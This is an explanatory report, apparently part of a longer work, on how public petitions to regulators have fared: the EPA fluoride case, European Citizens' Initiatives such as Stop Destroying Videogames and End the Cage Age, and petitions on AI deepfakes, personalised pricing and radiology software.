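In November 2016 Food & Water Watch, the Fluoride Action Network, and other campaigners and individuals petitioned the EPA to ban adding fluoride to drinking water. Many American water systems add it to prevent tooth decay. The petition cited studies linking fluoride to harm to the developing brain. The EPA refused in February 2017, saying the petitioners had not given a scientifically defensible basis for their claim, and the petitioners sued.

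The EPA argued that the petitioners should have to supply the equivalent of the full risk evaluation that the agency carries out before restricting a chemical. Judge Edward Chen rejected this argument in December 2019, according to *Federal Court Orders EPA to Regulate Fluoridation of Drinking Water under TSCA*, a commentary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. If he had accepted it, few outsiders could have used section 21.

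After a trial in June 2020, Chen paused the case without ruling, to wait for new studies and a review by the National Toxicology Program, a federal research body. He held a second trial in early 2024 and ruled that September that fluoride at 0.7 milligrams per litre, the recommended US level, posed an unreasonable risk of lowering children's IQ. The Daily Journal's *EPA can't ignore risk of fluoride brain damage, judge says* (2024) reported that he did not find that fluoridated water certainly caused harm.

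The National Toxicology Program had concluded, with moderate confidence, that exposure above 1.5 milligrams per litre was associated with lower IQ in children, but it had too little data to judge the effect of 0.7. Chen based his finding on the EPA's usual safety margin, which calls for people's exposure to be no more than a tenth of the level known to be harmful. He ordered the EPA to begin a rulemaking and let it choose the remedy.

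The EPA appealed, and continued the appeal under President Trump. It challenged Chen's handling of the case and the plaintiffs' standing, but not his scientific findings. In *Food & Water Watch v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, decided on 21 May 2026, the Ninth Circuit threw out his ruling. Both sides had asked him to decide on the evidence from the first trial, and the appeals court held that he had wrongly taken over the case by insisting on more. He must now rule on the first trial's evidence alone, without the final federal review or the studies published after that trial. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Michael Connett, complained in E&E News' *Court overturns landmark fluoride ruling, sides with EPA* that the judge would have to "travel back in time to August 2020".

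Chen must also reconsider standing. The EPA says that the only plaintiff whose standing matters has water that naturally contains fluoride, so a ban on adding fluoride would not help that plaintiff, according to Mondaq's *Trump EPA Seeks Reversal of Ruling That Typical Levels of Drinking Water*. The plaintiffs asked the Ninth Circuit to clarify what new evidence Chen could consider on standing. In August 2026 they got an extension until 18 October to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, according to the court's docket for *Food & Water Watch v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026).

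Ten years after the petition, the EPA has made no rule in response. In December 2025 the plaintiffs asked for $9.5 million in legal fees, according to Law360's *Food & Water Watch, Inc. et al v. Environmental Protection Agency*, but the later ruling against them puts that request in doubt.

The petitioners brought the EPA published studies that its scientists could have found for themselves. They contributed more by making the agency defend its reading of those studies in court, with expert witnesses on both sides. But the appeals ruling would create a problem for any petition about a fast-changing subject, because the evidence may improve a great deal in the years before a judgment, and a judge who waits for it against the parties' wishes may be overturned.

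### What the useful petitions have in common

The people who petitioned in these cases could see the harm, or signs of it, without the regulator's help. Volunteers can count owls, a driver knows whether a door will open, and researchers can compare children's test scores with their mothers' exposure to fluoride. Outsiders are in a weaker position when the evidence is in a company's files, as the acceleration petition showed. They can still report a pattern, but the regulator needs the power to get the records.

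Expertise outside government also matters. The Center for Biological Diversity could write 1,145 pages about mussels, fish and other aquatic life because biologists had studied them. The fluoride plaintiffs could call on academic researchers who knew the subject as well as the EPA's witnesses did. A car owner can report a defect without that kind of support, but someone with technical knowledge has to test whether the report is right.

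The law also gave officials a narrow question to answer. The Service has to decide whether a species is in danger, and the EPA whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk. When Thrivent petitioned the SEC under the APA, by contrast, the agency could say that it had other priorities without discussing whether the rules were lawful. With a specific test, petitioners know what evidence to collect, and a judge can see whether the agency has dealt with it.

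Courts enforce petition rights under the wildlife and chemicals laws but generally not for vehicle defects. NHTSA sometimes acts on petitions anyway, so a regulator can learn from outsiders without a judge's order. Enforcement matters most when officials know about a problem and would rather leave it alone, as with the owl. But it also led the Service to work on whatever a court could most easily order it to do. A petition right for AI rules would carry the same risk, even if outsiders could see the harms as clearly as they can see owl numbers falling.

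## What has the European Citizens' Initiative achieved?

The organisers of a European Citizens' Initiative first need signatures, a million of which can oblige the European Commission to reply. Evidence alone, such as a botanist's proof that a plant is dying out, cannot make the Commission look at a rule. Petitions under the US wildlife and chemicals laws, by contrast, succeed or fail mostly on their evidence.

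### From registration to reply

Stop Destroying Videogames went through every stage and got its reply in June 2026. Some games run only while they can reach the publisher's servers, so buyers lose them when the publisher switches the servers off. The campaign followed Ubisoft's shutdown of its game The Crew in April 2024 (Rodriguez-Amat, *Stop Killing Videogames*, 2026). The organisers wanted an EU law requiring publishers to leave games playable when they stop supporting them.

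The organisers first ask the European Commission to register the initiative. The conditions, listed in the Commission's *General aspects*, are light. The initiative must fall within the Commission's powers, and it must not be abusive, frivolous or offensive, or conflict with EU values or fundamental rights. The Commission does not yet judge whether the idea is a good one. It registered the videogames initiative about six weeks after the organisers applied, and warned them that registration did not settle whether a law would be justified.

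Organisers collect signatures on paper or online, and since a reform in 2019 they can choose when their twelve-month collection period begins. People who sign must give either their address and date of birth or the number of an identity document, depending on the country, according to the European Citizens' Initiative Forum (2026), an EU website that advises organisers.

An initiative needs a million signatures, and at least seven countries must each reach a national minimum. That minimum is the number of members the country elects to the European Parliament multiplied by the Parliament's total membership. With today's 720 members, it is 69,120 signatures in Germany, which elects 96, and 4,320 in Malta, which elects six.

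This rule still allows signatures to be concentrated in one country. Organisers could collect about 31,000 signatures across the six smallest countries and the other 969,000 in Germany. In *From Petition to Policy*, a legal study of the first ten initiatives to complete the procedure, Brandt (2026) warns that an initiative can pass with strong support in a few countries and hardly any elsewhere. In practice, signatures have been less concentrated. Germany, Italy, France and Hungary, which have about half of the EU's population, supplied 60% of the signatures behind the fourteen initiatives that had succeeded by February 2026.

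National authorities check the signatures before the organisers can submit them. *Ongoing ECIs* (2026), a campaign group's list on citizens-initiative.eu, gives 1,448,270 signatures for the videogames initiative. About 1.29 million were valid, and the initiative met the minimum in 24 of the 27 countries.

The organisers submitted the initiative on 26 January 2026, met the Commission in February and spoke at a public hearing in the European Parliament in April. The Commission replied on 16 June. EU law required it to set out its legal and political conclusions, any action it intended to take, its reasons and a timetable.

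The reply came less than five months after submission, but 25 months after the organisers first applied. That is longer than the 19-month median in Walters's study of US agencies, where petitioners did not need a million supporters.

### Why the Commission need not propose a law

The EU treaties give the Commission an almost exclusive right to propose laws, and Article 11(4) only lets citizens invite it to use that right. The leading case concerns One of Us, an initiative against EU funding for research involving human embryos, which gathered more than 1.7 million signatures. In 2014 the Commission refused to propose anything, arguing that existing law already balanced scientific freedom against ethical standards, and the organisers lost their court challenge to the refusal.

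In *Puppinck and Others v Commission* (2019), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that the Commission must engage with an initiative's organisers and justify its conclusions, but can decide for itself whether to propose a law. This fits the Commission's role, because it is supposed to weigh the interests of the whole Union, and the million people who must sign an initiative are about 0.2% of the EU's 450 million.

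US petitioners are in a stronger position when a statute specifies what the agency must decide, as the Clean Air Act did in *Massachusetts v. EPA*. The organisers of a citizens' initiative rarely have a test like that to enforce.

Courts have been more willing to intervene when the European Commission refused even to register an initiative. Agence Europe, a news agency, reports about 20 refusals between May 2012 and October 2014. When the Commission later proposed reforming the rules, it put the refusal rate at 30% of requests.

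In 2017 the General Court, the EU's lower court, overturned two of these refusals. One concerned Minority SafePack, an initiative on the rights of national minorities, and the other Stop TTIP, which opposed a planned trade agreement with the United States. The organisers of Stop TTIP had already gathered more than three million signatures without registration, but these had no legal effect. By the time they won in court, they no longer wanted to collect signatures, and the registered initiative closed with none.

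Refusals have since become uncommon. *15 years of the European Citizens' Initiative* (2026), a review by the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), counts 24 refusals up to March 2026. The refused initiatives include requests to abolish bullfighting and to recommend singing the European anthem in Esperanto.

### How many initiatives succeed

Published totals differ because they cover different stages of the procedure. Soler (2025) reported in *With fewer than 10% answered* that the Commission had replied to only ten of 144 initiatives, but the 144 appear to include 23 that it had refused to register. The Forum counts fourteen successful initiatives, meaning those with enough valid signatures, while PISM counts the twelve that received a reply. Together, the two sets of figures show where every request stood in early March 2026.

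| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Requests to register | 151 |
| Refused by the Commission | 24 |
| Registered | 127 |
| Withdrawn by the organisers | 27 |
| Short of a million signatures or the national minimums | 73 |
| Valid | 14 |
| Answered | 12 |

Another thirteen registered initiatives were still under way or had not reported a result.

The total has grown since then. Müller (2026), in *Can European Citizens' Initiatives push Brussels to act and bring change?*, put it at 129 registrations in May, and the Commission's later registrations bring it to around 135. The campaign group's list has only 128 because it counts double registrations once and leaves out some newer initiatives, such as one on basic income from July.

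The two valid initiatives without a reply in March were the one on videogames and one calling for a ban on conversion practices, which try to change people's sexual orientation or gender identity. The Commission's deadline for both has passed. On 12 November 2026, organisers submitted the signatures for a fifteenth valid initiative, which calls on the EU to suspend its association agreement with Israel (European Commission, 2026). The Commission has until May 2027 to reply.

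Of the 114 initiatives with a known result in March, 14 (12%) succeeded. The campaign group's list gives signature totals for 61 closed initiatives that fell short. Their median was about 18,000 signatures. Twenty-seven collected fewer than 10,000, and only three passed 300,000. Stop Cruelty Stop Slaughter is listed with 1.22 million signatures but is not among the 14 valid initiatives, so a listed total above one million does not guarantee success.

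Many Europeans have probably never had the chance to sign a European Citizens' Initiative. PISM cites a 2025 survey in which 78% of people said they knew little or nothing about how to influence EU decisions directly.

### Who organises and pays for them

Brandt, citing Eleni Ilia's 2024 study of the instrument's first twelve years, argues that well-funded or highly organised interest groups, rather than grassroots movements, often lead the initiatives. Organisers' declared funding mostly supports this. Nine of the fourteen successful campaigns declared €140,000 or more, and two of them, Save Cruelty Free Cosmetics and Fur Free Europe, declared around €2 million each.

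Nine of the twenty campaigns that declared more than €100,000 in funding had succeeded by February 2026, compared with five of the 107 or so with less. At least one of the other eleven was still collecting signatures. Another, Good Clothes, Fair Pay, which campaigned on wages in the clothing industry, collected only 216,100. Money probably helps, since campaigners have to translate their material and work in several countries at once. But a campaign that is going well also attracts donors, so money alone doesn't explain the whole difference.

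A few campaigns did well with very little money. The organisers of the initiative on conversion practices declared no funding, and those behind Stop Destroying Videogames declared only about €20,000. The Israel initiative collected 1.3 million signatures in six months, and its organisers had declared less than €100,000 by February 2026. All three concerned subjects many people already felt strongly about, and videogame players were easy to reach online.

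Established organisations also bring members and allies, which do not appear in the accounts. More than 170 organisations backed End the Cage Age, which was launched by the animal welfare charity Compassion in World Farming. Over 250 groups, including businesses that sell cruelty-free products, supported Stop Vivisection, which opposed animal testing. There may also be a Brussels network among organisers, since the Forum's figures show that 95 of them lived in Belgium but only 50 were Belgian.

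These organised interests differ greatly from those that did best in Walters's study of US petitions. Five of the fourteen successful initiatives were about animal welfare, and none came from an industry association. Businesses have little use for a procedure that requires a million signatures to get a reply, because they can usually get a meeting without it. They are more likely to influence an initiative later, when the Commission is working out how to respond.

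### What the replies led to

Brandt compares the Commission's responses to the ten initiatives it had answered by September 2025 and finds three patterns. Initiatives that matched the Commission's existing plans influenced laws. Others ran into limits on the EU's powers or touched on ethical disputes that the Commission would not reopen. In recent cases the Commission has taken up the subject, promised studies and consultations, and put off a decision, a pattern Brandt calls temporal deferral.

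The organisers of the Right2Water initiative wanted EU law to recognise water as a human right and to keep water services out of market liberalisation. The Commission declined to create the right. But EU lawmakers left water out of a directive they were negotiating on concessions, the contracts by which public bodies hand services to private firms. A new drinking water directive in 2020 cited the initiative and required governments to improve access for vulnerable people. Brandt attributes this success to timing, since the Commission already had similar concerns during the negotiations.

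The organisers of an initiative against glyphosate, a weedkiller, asked for a ban and for changes to how the EU assesses pesticides. The Commission refused the ban, citing two EU agencies that had not classified the chemical as causing cancer, but it renewed approval for five years instead of the maximum fifteen. It also proposed a law, adopted in 2019, that gives the public automatic access to the studies companies submit when the EU assesses risks in the food chain. Outsiders could use these studies in later disputes.

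Minority SafePack collected more than 1.1 million signatures for nine proposals on language, culture and equal treatment after its organisers won a court case over its registration in 2017. The European Parliament supported the proposals, but the Commission rejected all nine in January 2021, saying that it lacked the power to act or that existing measures were enough. The General Court upheld the refusal in 2022 and the Court of Justice did the same in 2025, twelve years after the organisers first tried to register the initiative.

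Soon afterwards the Commission also refused to act on an initiative about regional cultures and EU development funding. *A heavy blow to direct democracy*, a statement by EFA, a European party of regional and minority movements that had backed the campaign, called both outcomes disappointing for the millions who had supported the initiatives. Parliament's support did not help Minority SafePack, nor did having more signatures than some campaigns the Commission treated more favourably.

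The table shows four initiatives to which the Commission responded by promising further work. Brandt describes the replies. The account of later developments also draws on the Commission's announcements and on The Good Lobby (2026), a group that advises several campaigns and has taken part in litigation on their side.

| Initiative | Demand | The Commission's reply | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
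| Save Bees and Farmers | 80% less synthetic pesticide by 2030 and none by 2035 | No new law, because a pesticide regulation was already pending (April 2023) | The Commission withdrew the pesticide regulation in February 2024 |
| Stop Finning | A ban on trade in detached shark fins | An assessment of possible measures (July 2023) | New customs codes to track the trade, but no proposed law by March 2026 |
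| Save Cruelty Free Cosmetics | A legislative plan to end animal testing | A plan without legislation (July 2023) | The Commission presented its plan in June 2026 |
| Fur Free Europe | A ban on fur farming and fur sales | A decision by March 2026, after scientific advice (December 2023) | The advice came in July 2025, and campaigners were still waiting at the start of March 2026 |

Some of this work was probably necessary. A ban on fur farming would close businesses, and officials need to know what the animals suffer and what the change would cost. But the Commission told the bee campaigners that a pending law would deal with their concerns, then withdrew the proposal ten months later. Campaigners who accept a promise of further work cannot know whether it will lead to a decision.

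The wait also gives opponents time to organise. The Good Lobby says the Commission held a closed workshop with the fur industry while the organisers' requests to meet the responsible commissioner went unanswered. It supported a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration. The Good Lobby is an interested party, but the unequal access it describes resembles what researchers found at the EPA.

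### End the Cage Age

The Commission gave its clearest promise to the organisers of End the Cage Age, who wanted to stop farmers keeping hens, pigs, rabbits and other animals in cages. They collected about 1.4 million signatures and met the minimum in 18 countries. In June 2021 the Commission said it would propose a ban covering all the animals in the initiative by the end of 2023. It carried out an impact assessment and a public consultation but never proposed the law.

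In November 2023 the organisers asked whether the Commission still meant to act and, if so, when. The Commission replied in February 2024 that it did, but that it needed more preparation and consultation, particularly with farmers. It gave no new date. According to *EU court rules Commission broke its promise to 'End the Cage Age'* (Apelblat, 2026), the Commission also refused to show the organisers its file on the initiative, which they had wanted to see after reports of lobbying by the farm industry. The organisers sued in March 2024.

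The General Court ruled on 25 November 2026 that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act. *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-151/24* (2026), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, summarises the reasoning. The regulation on citizens' initiatives requires the Commission to give a timetable for any action it intends to take. This duty continues after the first timetable runs out, so the Commission must publish a new one if it still intends to act. Citizens need the dates to take part in the debate, and the European Parliament needs them to judge the Commission's progress.

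The court rejected the organisers' claim for access to the file because that right does not cover the preparation of general measures, which include replies to citizens' initiatives and proposals for laws. The organisers can now find out when the Commission plans to act, but they can't use the right of access to learn who persuaded it to wait.

The ruling does not require the Commission to propose a ban. The European Institute for Animal Law & Policy's *EU Court Orders European Commission to Clarify Its Intentions on Cage-Free Reform* (2026) notes that the duty to update the timetable lasts only as long as the Commission intends to act. The Commission could therefore escape the duty by announcing that it had changed its mind, though this would do it some political damage. The institute also worries that the Commission will avoid promising future organisers action by a specific date.

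That worry is reasonable, because the rulings on horse soring and Coinbase gave US agencies a similar reason to commit to as little as possible in writing. The EU regulation limits how vague the Commission can be by requiring it to set out any action it intends to take. But the Commission can still respond by promising an assessment, as it did on shark fins.

The Commission had already resumed work on animal welfare rules before the judgment. Økologisk Nu's *Animal lovers rejoice after "historic victory"* (2026) reports that a strategy published in July promised new rules for laying hens and meat chickens by the end of 2026 and for pigs by July 2027, but left out ducks and rabbits. In *The European Court of Justice rules that the European Commission failed*, Byrne (2026) expected a plan for phasing out cages to come in December.

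A leaked draft would give EU egg producers until 2040 to stop using cages, according to FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026). If lawmakers adopted that date, the deadline would fall 22 years after the Commission registered the initiative.

The Commission has until about early February 2027 to appeal. Even if the ruling stands, it will mainly help the few organisers who have already won a promise. The General Court let the Commission set its own date, whereas the Ninth Circuit set deadlines for the EPA in the chlorpyrifos litigation.

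### Stop Destroying Videogames

The European Commission's reply on videogames is useful for thinking about AI because videogames are digital, their technology changes quickly, and companies control them after selling them. The thirteen-page *Communication from the Commission on the European Citizens' Initiative* (2026) explains the refusal in far more detail than the single paragraph the SEC first gave Coinbase.

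The Commission concluded that a legal duty to keep games playable would be disproportionate. Games combine copyrighted work, trademarks and material that publishers license from others, sometimes for a limited time. Publishers might have to reveal trade secrets or redesign games that depend on their servers. Players on unofficial servers could face security and safety problems. The Commission also mentioned the industry's difficulties, citing a survey in which 26% of European game developers had lost their jobs within a year.

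The Commission argued that consumers already have some protection. Publishers must tell buyers how long a contract lasts and how it can end. If a publisher switches off a game sooner than buyers could reasonably expect, they may be entitled to a partial refund. For example, a player who paid in advance for five years and lost the game after four could claim the price of the fifth. But the rules have applied only since 2022, and the Commission acknowledged that the Court of Justice had not yet interpreted them.

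Instead of a law, the Commission offered to discuss a voluntary code of conduct with the industry and consumer groups by the end of 2026, and to cover discontinued games in a report on the existing rules.

The campaigners gave officials useful evidence by compiling a list of games that publishers had shut down. No EU authority seems to have kept such a record, and the Commission relied on the campaigners' list to describe the problem. It accepted that there had been hundreds of shutdowns in recent years and that few publishers did anything to keep their games playable, but it disagreed with the campaigners about what the law should do.

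BEUC, the European consumers' organisation, told the Commission that some games, especially single-player ones, contact the publisher's servers only to check that the player has a valid copy. Those games could keep working without the publisher's help. The Commission recorded this point, but its objections apply mostly to complex online games, and it did not explain why a narrower duty covering only the simpler games would be disproportionate. BEUC also said that players mainly want to keep their games, whereas the Commission's account of existing law deals largely with information and refunds.

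A US petitioner could ask a court to review that omission, but after *Puppinck* the videogame organisers would find it hard to do the same.

Rodriguez-Amat thinks the initiative may still influence the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that the Commission is preparing. The British government had already refused a similar request. In California, by contrast, a Senate committee passed a bill in June 2026 that would in most cases require publishers to keep discontinued games usable.

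### Is setting the agenda enough?

Supporters of the European Citizens' Initiative say that it can change what politicians discuss even when the Commission refuses to propose a law. Nino Kavelashvili, an official ambassador for the instrument, gives the example of My Voice, My Choice, which asked for an EU fund to help women who cannot get a safe abortion in their own country. In February 2026 the Commission declined to create a fund but confirmed that governments could use an existing one, the European Social Fund Plus, for this purpose. Kavelashvili told Müller that without the initiative the issue might not be on the agenda.

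Five prime ministers publicly called on the Commission to act on the abortion initiative. According to The Good Lobby, no head of government had done this for an initiative before. Parliament voted in favour, and governments that want to help now know where to find the money. Women who travel for an abortion may benefit even though EU law has not changed.

The claim is harder to test for most other initiatives. When a campaign matches the Commission's plans, as Right2Water did, officials might have made much the same decision without it. A Commission spokesman told Soler that initiatives had "triggered" three laws: the drinking water directive, the rules on food safety studies and the Nature Restoration Law. The last is doubtful, because the Commission cited that law as a pending proposal when it declined to give the bee campaigners new legislation. PISM counts only the other two.

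Brandt defends the Commission's caution differently, arguing that it protects people who could never organise an initiative of their own. Countries disagree deeply about abortion and embryo research, and a campaign with money and a good network could win a million signatures for something most Europeans would reject. That is a good reason not to make initiatives binding, but it doesn't justify the Commission missing a date it chose itself or meeting only one side in private.

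Getting a subject onto the agenda is a real benefit when politicians have neglected it, but the Commission can then leave it there for years. Brandt concludes with "nuanced scepticism" but sees some progress since 2020, with more regular assessments and follow-up meetings. Brandt also quotes the legal scholar Erik Longo, who considers the follow-up still "weak and unconvincing".

Officials learned little about the problems from the signatures, since the Commission already knew that farmers kept hens in cages and that companies sold shark fins. They learned more from the list of dead videogames, which was useful regardless of the signatures. A researcher with evidence against a compute threshold would need to persuade a few specialists, but with an initiative might first spend two years and a lot of money persuading a million other people.

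## What has happened when people petitioned about AI?

Few people have tried either procedure on AI, and nobody has yet obtained a binding rule this way. The best-documented attempts concern deepfakes, online prices, automated decisions about consumers, medical imaging and facial recognition. In some cases, officials took up the subject but did less than the petitioner wanted.

### Deepfakes in campaign ads

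In 2023, Public Citizen, a US consumer group that often petitions and sues federal agencies, began working on deepfakes, which are realistic AI-generated images, videos or recordings of real people. It wanted the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law, to treat deceptive deepfakes of candidates as a form of fraud.

The FEC has six members, no more than three from one party, and needs four votes to act. In June 2023 the commission split three to three over whether to invite comments on the petition, so it went no further. Public Citizen's president, Robert Weissman, called the vote "a shocking failure even for a notoriously feckless agency".

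The group filed again on 13 July 2023. This petition named the regulation the group wanted changed and supplied the wording, according to the FEC's *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024). Under the proposal, candidates who misrepresented an opponent with deliberately false AI-generated content would face the existing penalties for fraud, unless the ad clearly disclosed that AI had generated the content and that the events were not real. The FEC published the petition in August and received more than 2,000 comments from members of Congress, party committees, campaign groups and individuals.

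Most of the argument was about what the existing law covers. It forbids candidates and their agents from pretending to speak or act for another candidate or party in a damaging way. It also forbids anyone from posing as a campaign to raise money. A candidate who publishes a fake video of an opponent does not obviously do either.

Public Citizen's best example came from Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign, which shared AI-generated images of Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, the former head of the US infectious diseases institute. According to The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns*, the Republican National Committee replied that the law prohibits impersonation, not deception in general. DeSantis's campaign had not posed as Trump's, so in the committee's view it had done nothing illegal. The Institute for Free Speech, an advocacy group, added that officials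 would struggle to judge whether such an image was meant to damage anyone, or to tell it from parody.

The group also cited a deepfake in which Paul Vallas, a candidate for mayor of Chicago, seemed indifferent to police killings. It showed what the technology could do, but the FEC has no authority over mayoral elections. Even supporters of the petition accepted that the ban on damaging misrepresentation does not apply to political action committees, which raise and spend money on elections. Many deepfakes would therefore not have been covered by the rule.

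On 19 September 2024 the FEC voted not to start a rulemaking. The decision came fourteen months after the second petition, quicker than the nineteen-month median in Walters's study, but less than seven weeks before the presidential election. In a single page of reasons, the FEC said that the law was "technology neutral" and already applied to fraud committed with AI, so it would deal with particular technologies case by case.

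The FEC also adopted an interpretive rule, a form of guidance that does not bind campaigns. In *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024), it listed AI-assisted media alongside forged signatures and altered documents as ways of committing the same fraud.

That settled a point that was barely in dispute. The Republican National Committee could agree that the law covers AI and still maintain that the Trump and Fauci images were legal, because its objection was about impersonation. Public Citizen had asked the FEC to clarify whether a false picture of an opponent counts as fraudulent misrepresentation, but the FEC did not say.

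Sean Cooksey, the FEC's Republican chairman, defended the refusal partly by saying that the issue was new and the agency had little experience with it. A regulator that writes definitions too early may have to live with bad ones, but an agency could use Cooksey's argument to refuse almost any petition about a new AI harm. Ellen Weintraub, the Democratic vice chair, thought the FEC could have made a rule before the election if it had moved faster. She accepted that its powers were limited, but said it could at least have clarified what counts as misrepresentation and whether a disclaimer makes a difference.

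### Two petitions to the Federal Trade Commission

In February 2020, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, made a much broader request to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and unfair or deceptive business practices. EPIC argued in its *Petition for Rulemaking Concerning Use of Artificial Intelligence in Commerce* that companies were already harming people through opaque AI decisions about jobs, credit, healthcare and housing. It asked the FTC to define those harms in a rule and to enforce several existing sets of AI principles, including those of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

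The FTC confirmed that it had the petition and declined to say more, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Should Regulate Artificial Intelligence, EPIC Petition Says* (2020). In March 2021 the agency set up a group to write more rules, and EPIC (2021) responded by reminding it of the petition. EPIC also explained that it wanted a rule, even though deceptive practices were already illegal, because such a rule would let the FTC seek civil penalties for each violation.

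The FTC came closest to making a rule in 2022, when it put out an early request for comments on "commercial surveillance", the way companies collect and use personal data. EPIC (2022) sent in its views, but no rule followed. Nearly seven years after EPIC filed its petition, the FTC seems never to have formally granted or denied it.

The public record of Andrew Gonzalez's petition is fuller, because the FTC began publishing petitions for comment in 2021. Gonzalez wrote as an ordinary online shopper. The four-page *Petition for Rulemaking Regarding Deceptive Pricing Architecture and Algorithmic Market Manipulation* (2025) asked for a rule requiring companies to disclose when they use AI to set prices, rank products or decide who is eligible for a service, and when they use other companies' data to profile customers.

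Its main evidence was an invented story about two neighbours shopping for the same emergency generator. The seller's AI infers from Sarah's searches that she is worried about power cuts and shows her a price of $850, while Jason, who often compares prices, sees $650. The story makes the concern clear, but Gonzalez gave no example of a real company doing this. Shoppers would find it hard to get one, since they can't see what price a website is showing somebody else, or why.

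The FTC stamped Gonzalez's petition as filed on 20 January 2026 and published it three days later. On 27 January, with almost four weeks left in the comment period, Chris Mufarrige, the head of the agency's consumer protection bureau, told a privacy conference that there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" in its rulemaking plans. Coyer (2026) also reported in *FTC to Avoid AI Regs, Focus on Kids' Privacy, Sparing Rulemaking* that the FTC had recently set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing assistant, citing President Trump's AI Action Plan.

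The petition received eight comments, according to the Federal Register website. One came from a coalition of consumer groups and law school organisations, which supported Gonzalez and asked the FTC to treat the coalition's comments as a petition if it did not grant the original one.

Then the FTC took up the subject anyway. On 19 August 2026 it voted two to zero to publish a draft policy statement on personalised pricing, the practice of using someone's personal data to estimate what they will pay. The *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) says that if shoppers reasonably expect everyone to see the same price, a business that personalises it should tell them so and explain the basis for the price and the types of data behind it. It adds that failing to do this would probably be unfair or deceptive, and therefore already illegal.

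The FTC wants businesses to disclose more about prices than Gonzalez asked for, and its draft applies whether or not they use AI. But the draft does not cover how companies rank products or decide who is eligible for a service, and it creates no new legal duty. The FTC would have to show in each case that a company had broken the general law, and it could not seek the civil penalties available when a company breaks a rule.

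Gonzalez probably did not cause this. The FTC was already studying the practice in July 2024, when Andrew Ferguson, now its chairman, wrote a separate opinion on it. The draft attributes the concern to the public, Congress and state legislatures. *FTC Algorithmic Pricing Comments*, a timeline kept by the consumer group TINA.org, still listed no decision on the petition itself by late November 2026.

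The FTC also admitted in the draft that nobody knows much about how widely businesses personalise prices. In October it ordered nine airlines, ride-hailing firms and food delivery companies to hand over details, as it announced in *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation Inquiry* (2026). Gonzalez had to rely on a story because only an agency with the power to demand records could get these facts.

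Mufarrige's remark has held up so far, if it refers to binding rules. In July 2026 the FTC proposed another policy statement, on deception by companies that sell AI systems. Ferguson told senators this year that a Biden-era plan for rules on AI and algorithmic pricing would have imposed "staggering" compliance costs.

The FTC is less reluctant on other subjects. In November 2025 two campaign groups petitioned it to revive its "click to cancel" rule, which would have made subscriptions easier to cancel. A court had struck down the rule on procedural grounds that July. The FTC published the petition within weeks, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Quietly Reopens Click to Cancel Rulemaking in Response to Petition*. It began a new rulemaking about four months after the groups filed, which the same law firm describes in *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding*.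 The comparison is a little unfair to the agency, which had already done years of work on subscriptions, but it shows that the FTC can respond quickly to a petition when its leaders want a rule.

The FTC published a second petition from Gonzalez in April 2026. PolicyRisk's *Car Buyer's Plea* (2026) describes it as a request for clearer information about car loans, unrelated to AI.

### Radiology software

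Companies have also petitioned to loosen AI regulation. Harrison.ai makes software that helps radiologists read medical images. Before selling such a product in the United States, a company normally has to send the FDA a "510(k)" notification showing that the product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. The FDA cleared at least 255 AI devices for radiology this way in 2025.

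Harrison.ai asked the FDA to stop requiring clearance for four types of software that detect, diagnose or prioritise suspicious findings. The exemption would apply only to manufacturers that had already obtained clearance for a similar product and had a plan for monitoring new ones after release. According to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, the company called the US process burdensome and badly suited to fast-changing AI, and said it often led manufacturers to offer American hospitals a reduced version of their products.

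Harrison.ai's petition had an unusually favorable deadline. Under the federal device law, as the FDA explained when it invited comments, a petition of this kind counts as granted if the agency does not respond within 180 days. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that Harrison.ai filed on 22 October 2025 and the FDA refused on 1 April 2026. The refusal came after 161 days, 19 days before the deadline.

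The reply ran to sixteen pages. Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, sets out the main reasons:

- A manufacturer that has cleared one product has not shown that it can develop a different one safely. Software that finds a possible tumour needs different tests from software that scores how suspicious a tumour looks.
- Radiologists cannot always spot the software's mistakes by looking at the image, as the company had claimed. In breast screening it often takes a biopsy to find out whether a warning was right.
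- Manufacturers would decide for themselves how much monitoring a product needed, and the petition gave the FDA no way to check their plans.

The two sides also disagreed about how to interpret the safety record. Harrison.ai pointed out that there had been few reports of harm from these devices. The FDA replied that false positives are not normally recorded as adverse events, and that its own reviews might be the reason for the low numbers, as Aguilar (2026) reports in *FDA rejects proposal to deregulate AI devices*.

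The agency had better evidence in its own files. Over several years, it had put on hold every application for one category of software, for reasons that included problems with performance tests or results. Many of these applications came from manufacturers that already had a cleared product, the group Harrison.ai wanted to exempt.

More than 45 public comments came in, and most opposed the exemption. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) warned that the exemption would cover entirely new products as well as small changes to existing ones, and that developers had trained most imaging models only on data from past patients.

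The FDA refused even though the Trump administration had told it to remove barriers for companies developing health AI. Aguilar adds that the new head of the agency's digital health centre once worked for a Harrison.ai subsidiary. The agency therefore had a good opportunity to favour industry if it was inclined to. One refusal cannot rule out regulatory capture, but a detailed public answer makes it much easier to check whether an agency decided on the merits. The FDA also pointed the company to an existing alternative, a "predetermined change control plan", which lets a manufacturer get planned updates approved in advance.

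In an earlier petition, filed in February 2023, an industry group called the Clinical Decision Support Coalition asked the FDA to withdraw its September 2022 guidance on software, some of it using AI, that advises doctors on diagnosis and treatment. The coalition argued that the agency was regulating software that Congress had exempted. The FDA issued looser guidance in January 2026, nearly three years later, but the change of government is a more likely explanation than the petition.

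### Facial recognition in Europe

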